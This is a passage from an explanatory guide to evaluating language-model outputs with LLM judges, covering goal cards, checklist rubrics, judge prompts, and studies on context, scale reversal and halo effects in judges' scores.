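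Malaviya and colleagues changed the judges' instructions along with the context, however. Without context, the LLM judge simply chose the better response. With context, it had to check every follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of them. Ties in the first pair then fell from 7.9% to 0.3%, as one would expect if the judges were counting how many of nine requirements each response met. Some of the switch may come from this new question. A cleaner test would use one instruction throughout and add only the context. (Human judges ticked off the requirements too, yet their preferences moved less.)

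The experiment shows that LLM judges' rankings on bare queries can depend on goals that the judges themselves supply. It can't show that the new rankings are right, because models invented the contexts and the people who wrote the queries never confirmed them. Agreement between judges doesn't show they are right either, since judges that apply the same wrong requirements will also agree. GPT-4o also chose the follow-up answers, so it may have chosen details that its own responses already assumed, which would help it against Gemini.

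In a further analysis, Gemini-1.5-Pro rated GPT-4o's default responses as best suited to Western, higher-income, and young or middle-aged users, which gives some idea of the user a model assumes. Human ratings of a small sample correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income. An LLM judge that has to infer the goal might well assume a similar user.

### Later tests with real votes and real users

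*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,794 real votes on creative and everyday requests. Two reviewers checked 50 of the response pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them, so many of the votes probably depended on what the particular user wanted.

For each pair, GPT-4o wrote criteria that would favour one response and criteria that would favour the other. Given the criteria, GPT-4.1 picked the matching response 95.7% of the time when they supported the user's actual choice and 89.3% when they supported the opposite choice. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. Stated criteria therefore largely determine the verdict, but the judge's own preferences still have some influence. A card written in advance would probably give lower figures, because GPT-4o saw both responses before writing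 the criteria.

Opposite criteria also produced nearly opposite rankings of twelve models, with a correlation of −0.83. DeepSeek-R1 came first for readers who wanted depth and last for readers who wanted concise answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse.

How the evaluator words the goal also affects the judge's accuracy. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which each prompt has two contexts, each favouring a different response. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the version with nutritional facts, while a student in a business competition needs the one about sales. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 74.8% of the time when the context was a scenario, and 90.1% when it was a short criterion such as "considers the economic impact". People scored 95% and 97% on a sample. A card should therefore state the needs that follow from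 the user's situation rather than leave the judge to infer them.

Some judges ignore context altogether. Pitis and colleagues told judges to rate poor responses higher, but Llama 3 8B still chose the response the user had preferred in 69.8% of Chatbot Arena pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39.3%, whereas exactly reversing its usual verdicts would have given 28%. These are old models, but the test is easy to repeat on a current judge.

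Balepur and colleagues first tested their research assistant on synthetic users, where it did well, and then interviewed 21 people who used it. The interviews revealed nine kinds of error that the LLM judges had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. When LLM judges tried to predict the users' satisfaction ratings, they never did better than always guessing the most common rating. Tests on synthetic users can show whether a judge responds to a stated goal, but finding out whether anyone has that goal requires studying actual users.

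### When a prompt has several plausible goals

If the evaluator can't tell which of several goals a prompt serves, or if many people send the same prompt with different goals, the judge should score each output against each goal separately. The evaluator then weights the scores by how common the goals are and reports the separate scores beside the weighted average. Pitis and colleagues use the same weighting in their formal model, where the value of a response to a prompt is its average value across contexts, weighted by each context's probability.

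Suppose that 80% of the people who ask whether coffee is good for them are healthy and curious, and 20% have high blood pressure. A judge gives three answers these invented scores:

| Answer | Healthy user (80%) | High blood pressure (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, lists benefits | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Written for high blood pressure | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Covers both cases briefly | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

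The generic answer wins on average, but for one user in five it is the worst of the three. A developer who looked only at the average would choose that answer. A developer who also looked at the separate scores might accept a loss of 0.4 points to avoid giving poor advice to people with a medical condition. The choice depends on how bad an answer that scores 2 would be for the user who receives it, which the average doesn't measure.

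The result also depends on the weight given to each goal. The targeted answer scores higher on average only when more than 40% of users have high blood pressure. An evaluator who wrongly put the share at 50% would prefer the targeted answer by 0.5 points, when the generic one should lead by 1.0, even though every individual score was right. Pitis and colleagues show that the total error in such a comparison can't exceed the error from misjudging responses for a given goal plus the error from misjudging how likely each goal is. In this example the whole 1.5-point error comes from misjudging how likely each goal is, so usage logs or a short survey might reduce it, but a better judge would not. If the shares are guesses, the evaluator should check whether the winner changes across the plausible range.

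Scoring against a single goal can also penalise a sensible reading of an ambiguous question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives the example "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference goal was to learn who played the girl in the 2003 film. A model instead explained that the two characters have no names, and made clear how it had read the question. The judge ignored the reference and marked the answer correct. The answer was wrong by the reference, but a real user could have seen the misunderstanding at once and asked again.

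### Measuring movement towards a goal

A formula can replace the judge for some goals. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures steerability, which is how reliably a model can produce what different users ask for. Models were asked to rewrite texts with specified changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on all four properties, so the original text, the goal and the output became points in the same space.

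The steering error is the distance from the output to the goal. Chang and colleagues split it into miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is the part of the error along the requested direction, measured as a share of the requested change. Side effects are the part at right angles to that direction, measured as a share of the distance the text moved.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 with formality unchanged. The output reaches 0.6 on both. It falls 0.1 short on difficulty and drifts 0.3 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the requested change, 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The text moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so side effects are 0.3 ÷ 0.42 = 0.71. A judge that checked only whether the text had become harder to read would probably pass this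 output.

Llama 3.3 70B typically caused large side effects, with a median side-effect score of 0.718 across 2,048 rewriting requests. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 when the properties were chosen at random. The model did worse when a request went against the usual pattern, such as making text harder to read but less formal, than when both properties were supposed to move together (0.535 compared with 0.404).

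Neither part of the error is a good target by itself. In a simpler version with two properties, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, which caused no side effects but made no progress. Training it to reduce the full steering error cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119 and ended the copying, but side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160.

Most purposes have no such formula. Word counts and sentence lengths can't show whether a report helps a board reach a decision. The distinction still applies to goal cards, which should list what the output must leave unchanged as well as what it should achieve. For example, someone who wants a contract in plainer language also needs its legal meaning to stay the same.

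### Goals that are unclear, unstated or changing

When a user has not settled on a goal, the most useful response may be a question. A judge that looks only for finished work would score that response poorly. The judge prompt in *GTAlign* addresses this by treating a thoughtful clarifying question as aligned with the user's intent when the request is unclear. A goal card should specify whether such a question counts as a good response and which questions are worth asking.

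The user's real need may also differ from the words of the request. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "where is Lin Wei?", which may be a way of asking whether Lin Wei is free to talk. When annotators sorted 25 such queries by the kind of hidden need, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can often recognise an unstated need, but not reliably enough to leave one evaluator's guess unchecked.

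Guessing too freely at unstated needs can also override what the user said. In Balepur and colleagues' synthetic tests, 16 to 28% of the suggestions tailored to a user's profile conflicted with the user's query, compared with 7 to 11% of the generic ones. A safe rule is to treat the written request as binding and add an inferred need only if it is compatible with that request. If the evaluator thinks the user asked for the wrong thing, it should ask the user or, if it can't, record its alternative reading as another plausible goal.

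The judge prompt in *Drift No More?* (2025) includes the user's goal, a profile and the whole conversation so far, but a fixed goal becomes outdated if the user changes direction mid-conversation. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has every model respond from the same point in a recorded conversation. Evaluators can combine the two methods by saving the card as it stood at that point and judging every model's next response against it.

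If the goal changes between rounds of testing, the evaluator should write a new version of the card and rescore any older outputs that remain in the comparison. The goal may change because the user learns something from an output, such as that the planned project is illegal. The old card might penalise that output for not delivering the plan, so scoring it against both versions is more informative than using either one alone.

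### Writing a goal card

Peng recommends writing an independent statement of intent for each task before writing any of the prompts under test. Ideally its author doesn't write the prompts. The following procedure puts that advice together with the findings above:

1. Copy the request exactly as the user wrote it.
2. Ask the user what they will do with the output, who will read it, and what would make it useless. If the user isn't available, ask someone in the same role or read similar past requests.
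3. Go through the eight headings of Peng's prompting tool to check for gaps, such as a missing deadline or tone. Keep a detail only if changing it would change the ideal output.
4. Write the needs as short statements that a reader could check, and add anything the output must leave alone.
5. Mark each entry as stated or inferred, and ask the user to confirm the inferred ones.
6. If several purposes remain plausible, write a card for each and estimate how common each one is.
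7. Date the card, number the version, and give the same text to the judge with every output.

Here is a complete card for an invented user who asked about the online education market:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Analyse the online education market." |
| User | Owner of a language school in Lyon with 300 adult students (stated) |
| Purpose | Decide by 30 June whether to spend €40,000 on online evening courses (stated) |
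| Readers | The owner and two partners, who have no training in market research (stated) |
| Needs | 1. Evidence of demand among working adults in France (stated). 2. Prices of at least three competing courses (stated). 3. The number of students needed to recover the €40,000 (stated). 4. A recommendation, with the strongest reason against it (inferred, confirmed by the owner) |
| Already known | How online teaching works, and how the school's classroom courses perform (stated) |
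| Must leave alone | The school's classroom prices, which the partners have already fixed (stated) |
| Would make it useless | Only worldwide figures, or no prices (stated) |
| Free to vary | Format and order, and any length that takes under 20 minutes to read (inferred, confirmed by the owner) |
| Clarifying questions | Acceptable as a first response if they ask about location, budget or the decision (evaluator's rule) |
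| Other plausible goals | None, since the owner confirmed the purpose |
| Version | 1, dated 4 May, before any output existed |

The evaluator can then turn these needs into scoring criteria. A model that receives only the five-word request can't know about Lyon or the €40,000, so its output will probably score low. That score is fair if the evaluator wants to measure how well the prompt and the model together served this owner, but it is a poor basis for ranking models on the bare request, since a model could win by happening to assume the right kind of user. To rank models this way, the evaluator should use several cards that reflect the people who send such requests, and give credit for asking a good question.

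## Writing the two rubrics and the judge's instructions

A goal card records what the user needs, but the judge also needs a rule for turning that record into a score. Peng's goal-alignment rubric has five levels, paraphrased here:

- 5: The audience, purpose, depth and format are all exactly right, and the user can use the output at once.
- 4: The output achieves the main goals, with small gaps in depth or detail.
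- 3: The output completes the task but heads in the wrong direction, like a literary essay for someone who needed a decision framework.
- 2: The output is generic, and the user would need at least three follow-up prompts.
- 1: The output is irrelevant or misses the purpose completely.

The levels use different criteria. A 5 depends on four features of the output, a 4 on depth and detail, a 3 on direction, and a 2 on how much work the user still has to do. If a report suits the purpose but is written for specialists when its readers are beginners, a judge could defend a 4, a 3 or a 2. Level 3 names the literary essay, but the essay also misses the purpose, which is how level 1 is described. Scoring detail here is also a problem because Peng already scores specificity as a quality dimension, so one passage with too little detail can lower both scores.

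The top level sounds demanding, yet more than half of the outputs from simple prompts reached it. The judge had no list of what an exact match would contain. Some evaluators try to limit top scores by reserving them for flawless outputs. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses judge prompts that give an output with even a minor flaw at most 4 on a five-point scale. The paper doesn't test whether this rule works, and a judge without such a list may not notice what is missing.

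Each level would be better tied to something a second reader could check. The version below assumes that the goal card marks each need as essential or helpful, with at least one of each. A need counts as met only if the judge can quote the passage that meets it. The scorer starts at 1 and stops at the first description that fits.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Something under "Would make it useless" is true of the output, or it meets no essential need |
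| 2 | It meets fewer than half of the essential needs, or it changes something the card says to leave alone |
| 3 | It meets at least half of the essential needs, but not all |
| 4 | It meets every essential need but misses a helpful one |
| 5 | It meets every need |

On the language school's card, the essential needs would be the evidence of demand, the competitors' prices and the number of students needed to recover the €40,000. The recommendation would be helpful rather than essential, because the partners can decide once they have the figures. Audience and format count only if the card lists a need that depends on them. The rubric excludes follow-up prompts because the judge can't observe them and they are an outcome to compare the score with. The main weakness is that the score depends on the card, so an output that overlooks a legal obstacle nobody listed could still get a 5.

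### A scale, a checklist or a direct comparison

This rubric is a short checklist that produces a numerical score. An evaluator could instead use a plain scale, report the checklist results directly, or ask the judge which of two outputs serves the goal better.

A plain 1-to-5 scale takes the least work of these, and it lets the judge respond to something the card's author forgot. But LLM judges are inconsistent with one another when they rate open-ended work this way. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures consistency within panels of raters by intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters differ little on the same text compared with the real differences between texts. On a 0-to-5 scale, LLM judges scored 0.969 when rating the similarity of two sentences, compared with 0.978 for people. For open-ended answers they scored 0.632, compared with 0.899 for people,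 and for summaries 0.573, compared with 0.930. LLM judges' ratings already agreed best with people's on the 0-to-5 scale, so changing the range of numbers probably won't help much.

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLM judges make these narrow judgments. (Yangda Peng, the first author, did not write the goal-alignment rubric.) Their benchmark, RuverBench, has 2,458 items, each with an output, one yes-or-no criterion and a human label. The outputs are research reports and records of coding agents at work. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the coding records average about 49,400.

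RuverBench uses balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's success rate on criteria the output meets with its success rate on criteria the output fails. Random answers would score 50. Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding records with 89.4. Human annotators scored 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding records, but these figures are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from settling disagreements between those same annotators.

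Even small error rates add up over a checklist. If a judge got each verdict right 94.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four verdicts on a four-item checklist right for about 80% of outputs. That accuracy also applies only to clear criteria. Yangda Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check against. They also dropped criteria that combined several independent conditions.

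By that standard, the fourth need on the school's card requires work. It combines two conditions, a recommendation and the strongest reason against it, and "strongest" is a matter of opinion. Two separate criteria would be easier to verify: the output contains a recommendation for or against spending the €40,000, and it includes at least one reason against that recommendation.

The judges' main errors were accepting partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The three leading judges mostly made errors on different items, with an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports. A second judge from another company might therefore catch errors that repeated votes from one judge would miss. The study tested only repeated votes, and most of their benefit came from the first three to five.

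Strict instructions are not reliably better than lenient ones. On coding records, telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Checking several criteria in one call had small, mixed effects when judging research reports, but on coding records every judge tested did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. A judge can probably check a whole goal card at once for a typical report, but a long record of an agent's work requires splitting the criteria into smaller batches.

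A checklist's yes-or-no verdicts don't show how well an output meets each need. Three accurate prices with dates and three bare numbers would both meet the school's second need. A direct comparison can detect that difference, so it is useful for choosing between outputs that meet every need. The judge should see the card and answer "Which output serves this goal better?", because "Which output is better?" encourages it to judge quality instead.

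Comparing responses in pairs still takes more judgments than scoring them, and it can't show whether the winner is good enough. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistencies between judges' scores and their pairwise choices, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the two methods as interchangeable.

A sensible default is to run the checklist on every output and compare only those that tie for the top score. The plain scale is best for goals that are hard to break into checklist items, such as comforting someone who wants to vent.

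### Requirements that do not apply

Peng's simple prompts all scored 5 for constraint adherence because they set no constraints. A "not applicable" option avoids this. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of judge prompts from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes a prompt for following instructions with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Not applicable". If the request contains no explicit instructions, the judge should choose "Not applicable", which produces no score. However, the same prompt requires the judge to answer "Yes" for a purely evasive response, so a model that says nothing useful gets full marks.

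The average should then cover only the criteria that apply. The evaluator adds up the weights of the criteria the output meets and divides by the total weight of all the criteria that apply. *InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests AI systems that support caregivers, rescales its weights this way for each scenario.

Suppose the three essential needs on the school's card have a weight of 3 each and the two helpful ones have a weight of 1 each. For every task, the evaluator also has a criterion, weighted 1, that the output follow the requested format. The card doesn't specify a format, so this criterion doesn't apply. An output that meets two essential needs and both helpful ones scores 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. Counting the format criterion as met would raise this to 0.75, and counting it as failed would lower it to 0.67.

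The evaluator should use the card to decide which criteria apply before anyone reads an output. Otherwise, a judge might mark "the prices are current" as not applicable to an output that left out essential prices, which would raise that output's average score. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* documents a tool for scoring AI agents. For most criteria, the tool lets the judge decide whether they are relevant to each response, so it carries this risk.

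The rubric above lowers the score of an output that breaks a prohibition but gives no credit for obeying one, because even a useless output obeys the instruction to leave classroom prices alone if it never mentions them.

"Not applicable" also differs from "cannot tell". *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of scoring, has a separate verdict for cases where the judge can't determine the answer. If the output lacks the evidence, the right verdict is "not met". If the judge lacks something it needs, such as an attachment, a person should review the case.

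Missing ratings can leave an average based on very few scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) excludes "N/A" ratings from its human labels, which leaves one fluency label based on four raters. An evaluator should report how many verdicts each average contains.

Tasks also differ in how many criteria they have. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, calculates the weighted share of criteria that each report meets, then averages these shares, weighting every task equally. If it pooled all the criteria instead, a task with twenty criteria would count five times as much as a task with four.

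### How numbering and wording affect verdicts

A judge that follows the rubric should rate an output the same way whether 5 means excellent or terrible. Kim and colleagues tested this with seven judges on five sets of outputs. Each judge scored every output with the normal rubric, then with the numbers reversed so that 1 meant excellent, then with the normal rubric again. On a five-point scale, subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it back.

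The repeat run shows how much a judge's scores vary when nothing changes. Gemma-4-31B gave summaries the same score in 97.7% of repeated judgments, but in only 80.8% with the scale reversed, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's agreement fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. Agreement fell by more than two points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never rose.

On summaries, six of the seven judges were most sensitive to reversal when scoring coherence or relevance and least sensitive when scoring consistency with the source. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier on criteria they can check against a reference, but note exceptions, including safety. A goal card gives the judge such a reference, which a plain goal-alignment scale, like relevance, lacks.

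Averaging the normal and reversed scores brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. A fairer test, using four judges on all five datasets, compared this with averaging two normal runs and with averaging two reversed runs. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 cases, so much of the benefit may come from running the judge twice. An evaluator can make high scores mean good on both rubrics and reverse the scale on a sample as a check.

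In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, judge medical answers from four models against criteria written by clinicians. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria alone, using about 43,000 of them. It reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88%.

Part of this is harmless, because answers will usually fail a criterion that demands a rare detail, and a classifier can learn that from the criterion's text. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested whether the judge responded to changes in the answer. Another model wrote pairs of answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it, and the researchers checked them. Across 493 pairs, the judge passed the answer that met the criterion and failed the other in only 37.7%. It reversed the two verdicts in 17.8% and gave both answers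 the same verdict in the rest.

A further test kept the answer the same but reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for the other. Usually, the judge answered "fail" both times. It also tended to answer "fail" more often when criteria were longer or had more negative wording, although the study doesn't show that the wording caused this.

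These failure rates probably don't apply to current judges. On RuverBench's research reports, the old and similarly small Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6, little better than chance, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1. The paired test is still worth copying. For each criterion, an evaluator can write one passage that meets it and one that doesn't, then replace the criterion or the judge if both passages get the same verdict.

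### What current evaluation tools measure

Some tools report intent separately. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* documents three such measures. Intent Resolution rates from 1 to 5 whether the agent correctly identified what the user wanted, with a pass mark of 3. Task Adherence measures whether the agent followed rules and constraints, and Task Completion measures whether it produced a usable deliverable that meets all the user's requirements. Task Completion is closest to goal alignment, because an agent can identify a goal and still fail to serve it. All three require the query and the response as inputs and have no separate field for a goal card, so an evaluator would have to put the card in the query.

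AWS has no separate goal score. Its helpfulness prompt combines overall quality and goal alignment in one seven-level rating, which covers the audience, the style, whether the response solves the task, and the user's unstated expectations. Under its completeness prompt, the judge does assess whether the response addresses the main intent, but must not penalise reasonable assumptions about an ambiguous question, so the literary essay on penalties could score well.

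Other tools score intent separately and then merge that score with the rest. Microsoft's example rubric for a restaurant-booking agent gives recognition of the user's intent a weight of 9 and general quality a weight of 5, out of a total of 31. The tool takes a weighted average of the 1-to-5 scores, and its sample results show that it then divides by 5. The lowest possible result is 0.2, not 0, so the default pass mark of 0.5 corresponds to an average of 2.5. An agent that scored 1 for intent and 5 for everything else would get 0.77 and pass.

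Mastra's *Prompt alignment scorer*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, gives intent 40% of the total, requirements 30%, completeness 20%, and format and tone 10%. A response with zero for intent and full marks elsewhere would score 0.60, on the border between "poor" and "moderate". In one documented example, a response that gives a sentence when the user asked for bullet points still scores 0.75, which counts as good alignment. Both tools return the separate scores with the total, so evaluators can use the intent score alone.

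### Two judge prompts and one output

The prompts below go to the judge in separate calls. The first is for overall quality:

```
Score the overall quality of the response from 1 to 5.

Consider accuracy, clarity, organisation and depth. Take the request
exactly as written, and do not guess who sent it or why.

A serious fault would mislead a reader or leave part of the request
unanswered. Any other fault is minor.

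5 = no faults
4 = minor faults only
3 = one serious fault
2 = two or more serious faults
1 = mostly wrong, incoherent or off the topic

List each fault with a short quotation, then give the score.

Request: {request}
Response: {response}
```

The second is for goal alignment. It asks only for verdicts, and the evaluator converts them to a score with the table at the start of this section:

```
Decide whether the response meets each need on the goal card.

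Answer MET only if you can quote the words that meet the need. Accept any wording with the same meaning. If the response meets only part of a need, or only promises to meet it, answer NOT MET.

Do not add needs of your own. Ignore style unless the card mentions it.

Then answer YES or NO:
A. Is anything under "Would make it useless" true of the response?
B. Does the response change anything under "Must leave alone"?

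Give a quotation or a one-sentence reason for every answer. Do not
give an overall score.

Goal card: {goal card}
Response: {response}
```

Here is an invented response to the school owner's request, "Analyse the online education market":

> In a 2025 survey of 2,000 working adults in France, 31% said they would take an evening language course online, up from 22% in 2021. Supply has grown too. Three courses for this group cost €290, €340 and €410 a term, and only the most expensive has live teaching in every session. Learners who leave usually blame inflexible hours, not price. The market therefore rewards providers that combine live teaching with flexible scheduling. New entrants should study their audience, build a distinctive offer and invest in quality.

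A judge that followed the first prompt could reasonably give this a 4. It is clear and well organised, with two minor faults: it doesn't name the survey, and its last sentence would suit almost any business. The second prompt should produce these answers:

| Item | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demand among working adults in France (essential) | MET | "31% said they would take an evening language course online" |
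| Prices of three competing courses (essential) | MET | "€290, €340 and €410 a term" |
| Students needed to recover the €40,000 (essential) | NOT MET | There is no calculation |
| Says whether to spend the money (helpful) | NOT MET | The advice is for "new entrants" in general |
| Gives a reason against its recommendation (helpful) | NOT MET | It makes no recommendation about the spending |
| A. Useless? | NO | It has French figures and prices |
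| B. Changes something it should leave alone? | NO | It doesn't mention classroom prices |

The response meets two of the three essential needs, so its goal-alignment score is 3.

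## Keeping the two scores independent

The invented response about online education scored 4 for overall quality and 3 for goal alignment. The goal alignment score is useful only if the judge assessed something different to reach it. A judge could also produce a 4 and a 3 by forming one general impression of the response and reporting it twice with a little variation.

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression pulls separate scores towards each other. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar generously. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research on halo in human raters, dating back to 1920, as a reason to have LLM judges score criteria separately.

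Discriminant validity is evidence that two scores meant to measure different things do so. Convergent validity is evidence that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity, checking whether a judge's scores correlated with people's. A judge can pass that check while measuring the wrong property. For example, if fluent summaries also tend to be relevant, a judge that responds only to relevance will still seem to agree with people about fluency.

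The correlation between the two scores doesn't show whether the judge keeps them independent either. A high correlation may reflect a real pattern in the responses, because a capable model often writes well and serves the user's goal at the same time, and a low one may only mean that one of the scores is noisy. Experiments that change one property of a text and leave the rest alone give clearer evidence.

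### Damaging one aspect of a text

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, first noticed the problem when GPT-3.5 rated news summaries on four criteria. Its scores for different criteria mostly correlated more strongly with one another than people's did. Its scores for one criterion also sometimes matched people's scores for a different criterion better than people's scores for that same criterion.

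They then had GPT-4 make 18 kinds of edit to each of 1,000 texts. One edit added spelling mistakes, another contradicted the source, and another deleted a sentence. Forty people judged a sample to establish which of 11 criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 scored the original and edited versions against one criterion at a time. The table shows how many points each score fell on average.

| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Agreement with the source | Informativeness |
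|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Some faults lowered the judge's scores sharply regardless of the criterion, while others had little effect even on the scores meant to measure them. Edits that contradicted the source left the grammar intact, but the grammar score still fell three quarters as much as the score for agreement with the source. Deleting a sentence should have lowered the informativeness score, but it barely changed any score.

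GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right scores but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The judge was still oversensitive to grammar and contradictions when Hu and colleagues gave it no criterion, so they attribute this to the model's default way of evaluating text. Both models are several generations old, so the sizes of these drops probably don't apply to current judges.

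*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested whether LLM judges follow the rubric or their own sense of good writing. It gave judges progressively more instruction and compared their scores with human ratings on 34 criteria. GPT-4-Turbo's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked only for quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described every score level.

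Another test used perplexity instead of a prompt. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values for more predictable text. On criteria about how well a text presents its content, such as fluency, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. A model's familiarity with a style of writing can therefore be mistaken for a judgment of quality.

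GPT-4-Turbo may have gained so little from the full rubric because it ignored the definitions, or because it already knew what "fluency" means. Correlations with human ratings can't show which. A goal card differs from a definition of fluency because no model knows a particular user's needs in advance. Full rubrics also helped more with unusual criteria. On one set of stories, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.273 with only the criterion's name to 0.340 with the full rubric.

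### Criteria that collapse into one

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each response with a baseline model's response. In a single call, each judge scored the comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall score.

The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. Some of that correlation could be real, since better models tend to do better on several criteria. But one would expect at least some tension between criteria such as completeness and conciseness, and with correlations this high, the criteria can provide little separate information.

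Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the five criteria. They fitted this equation to each judge's scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + remainder

Fitting chooses the weights (b₀ to b₅) that make the remainders as small as possible. R² is the share of the variation in verdicts that the criteria explain. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared remainders to the sum of the squared differences between each verdict and the average verdict. A second version of the equation adds squares and products of the criteria, in case the judge combines them in a more complex way. Feuer and colleagues use whichever version explains more of the variation.

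Even the better version left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For QwQ-32B, the unexplained share was 52% with reasoning and about 60% without. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and 87 to 90% without. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats this variation as implicit bias, but the equation can't distinguish a consistent preference outside the rubric from random variation. Scoring the same responses several times would help separate the two.

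These results also make a gap between overall quality and goal alignment harder to interpret. The judges' overall verdicts departed from their scores on the individual criteria, even though those scores hardly differed from one another. A response with a high quality score and a low goal score may have missed the user's purpose, or its quality score may contain a large component that no rubric explains.

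Averages can hide this. Arena-Hard Auto converts individual verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses. After that conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Evaluators should therefore test whether two scores are distinct by comparing them on individual outputs, not on model averages.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of halo in LLM judges. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded 2,377 student essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition. Each model scored every essay three times, except one that its provider withdrew before the English grading began. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

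ENEM essays receive up to 200 points for each of five competencies. A judge's five sub-scores will correlate even without halo, because strong writers do well on most competencies. The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. To remove the part that comes from real ability, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's overall level, the judge's average strictness and the difficulty of the competency. Residual halo is the average correlation between the parts of the sub-scores that the model doesn't explain.

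Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. If the two scores tend to be both above or both below their predictions across many essays, the judge's general opinion of each essay is probably affecting both.

Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Every judge showed some, but the amount varied so much that we can infer little about one judge from a finding about another.

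Whether this is worse than human halo is harder to determine. Sunkavalli's planned comparison used trained raters on the English essays, whose residual halo ranged from about 0 to 0.26, and it suggested that judges showed more. But the judges and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed everyone together:

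| Essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set, so this check found no credible sign that judges show more halo than trained people, though it doesn't establish that they show less. Sunkavalli added the check only after seeing the planned result and regards the question as unresolved. The human raters' halo figures rose from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when Sunkavalli analysed them together with the judges. Because the statistic depends so heavily on who else is in the analysis, an evaluator shouldn't compare halo figures from different studies.

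### What separate calls achieve

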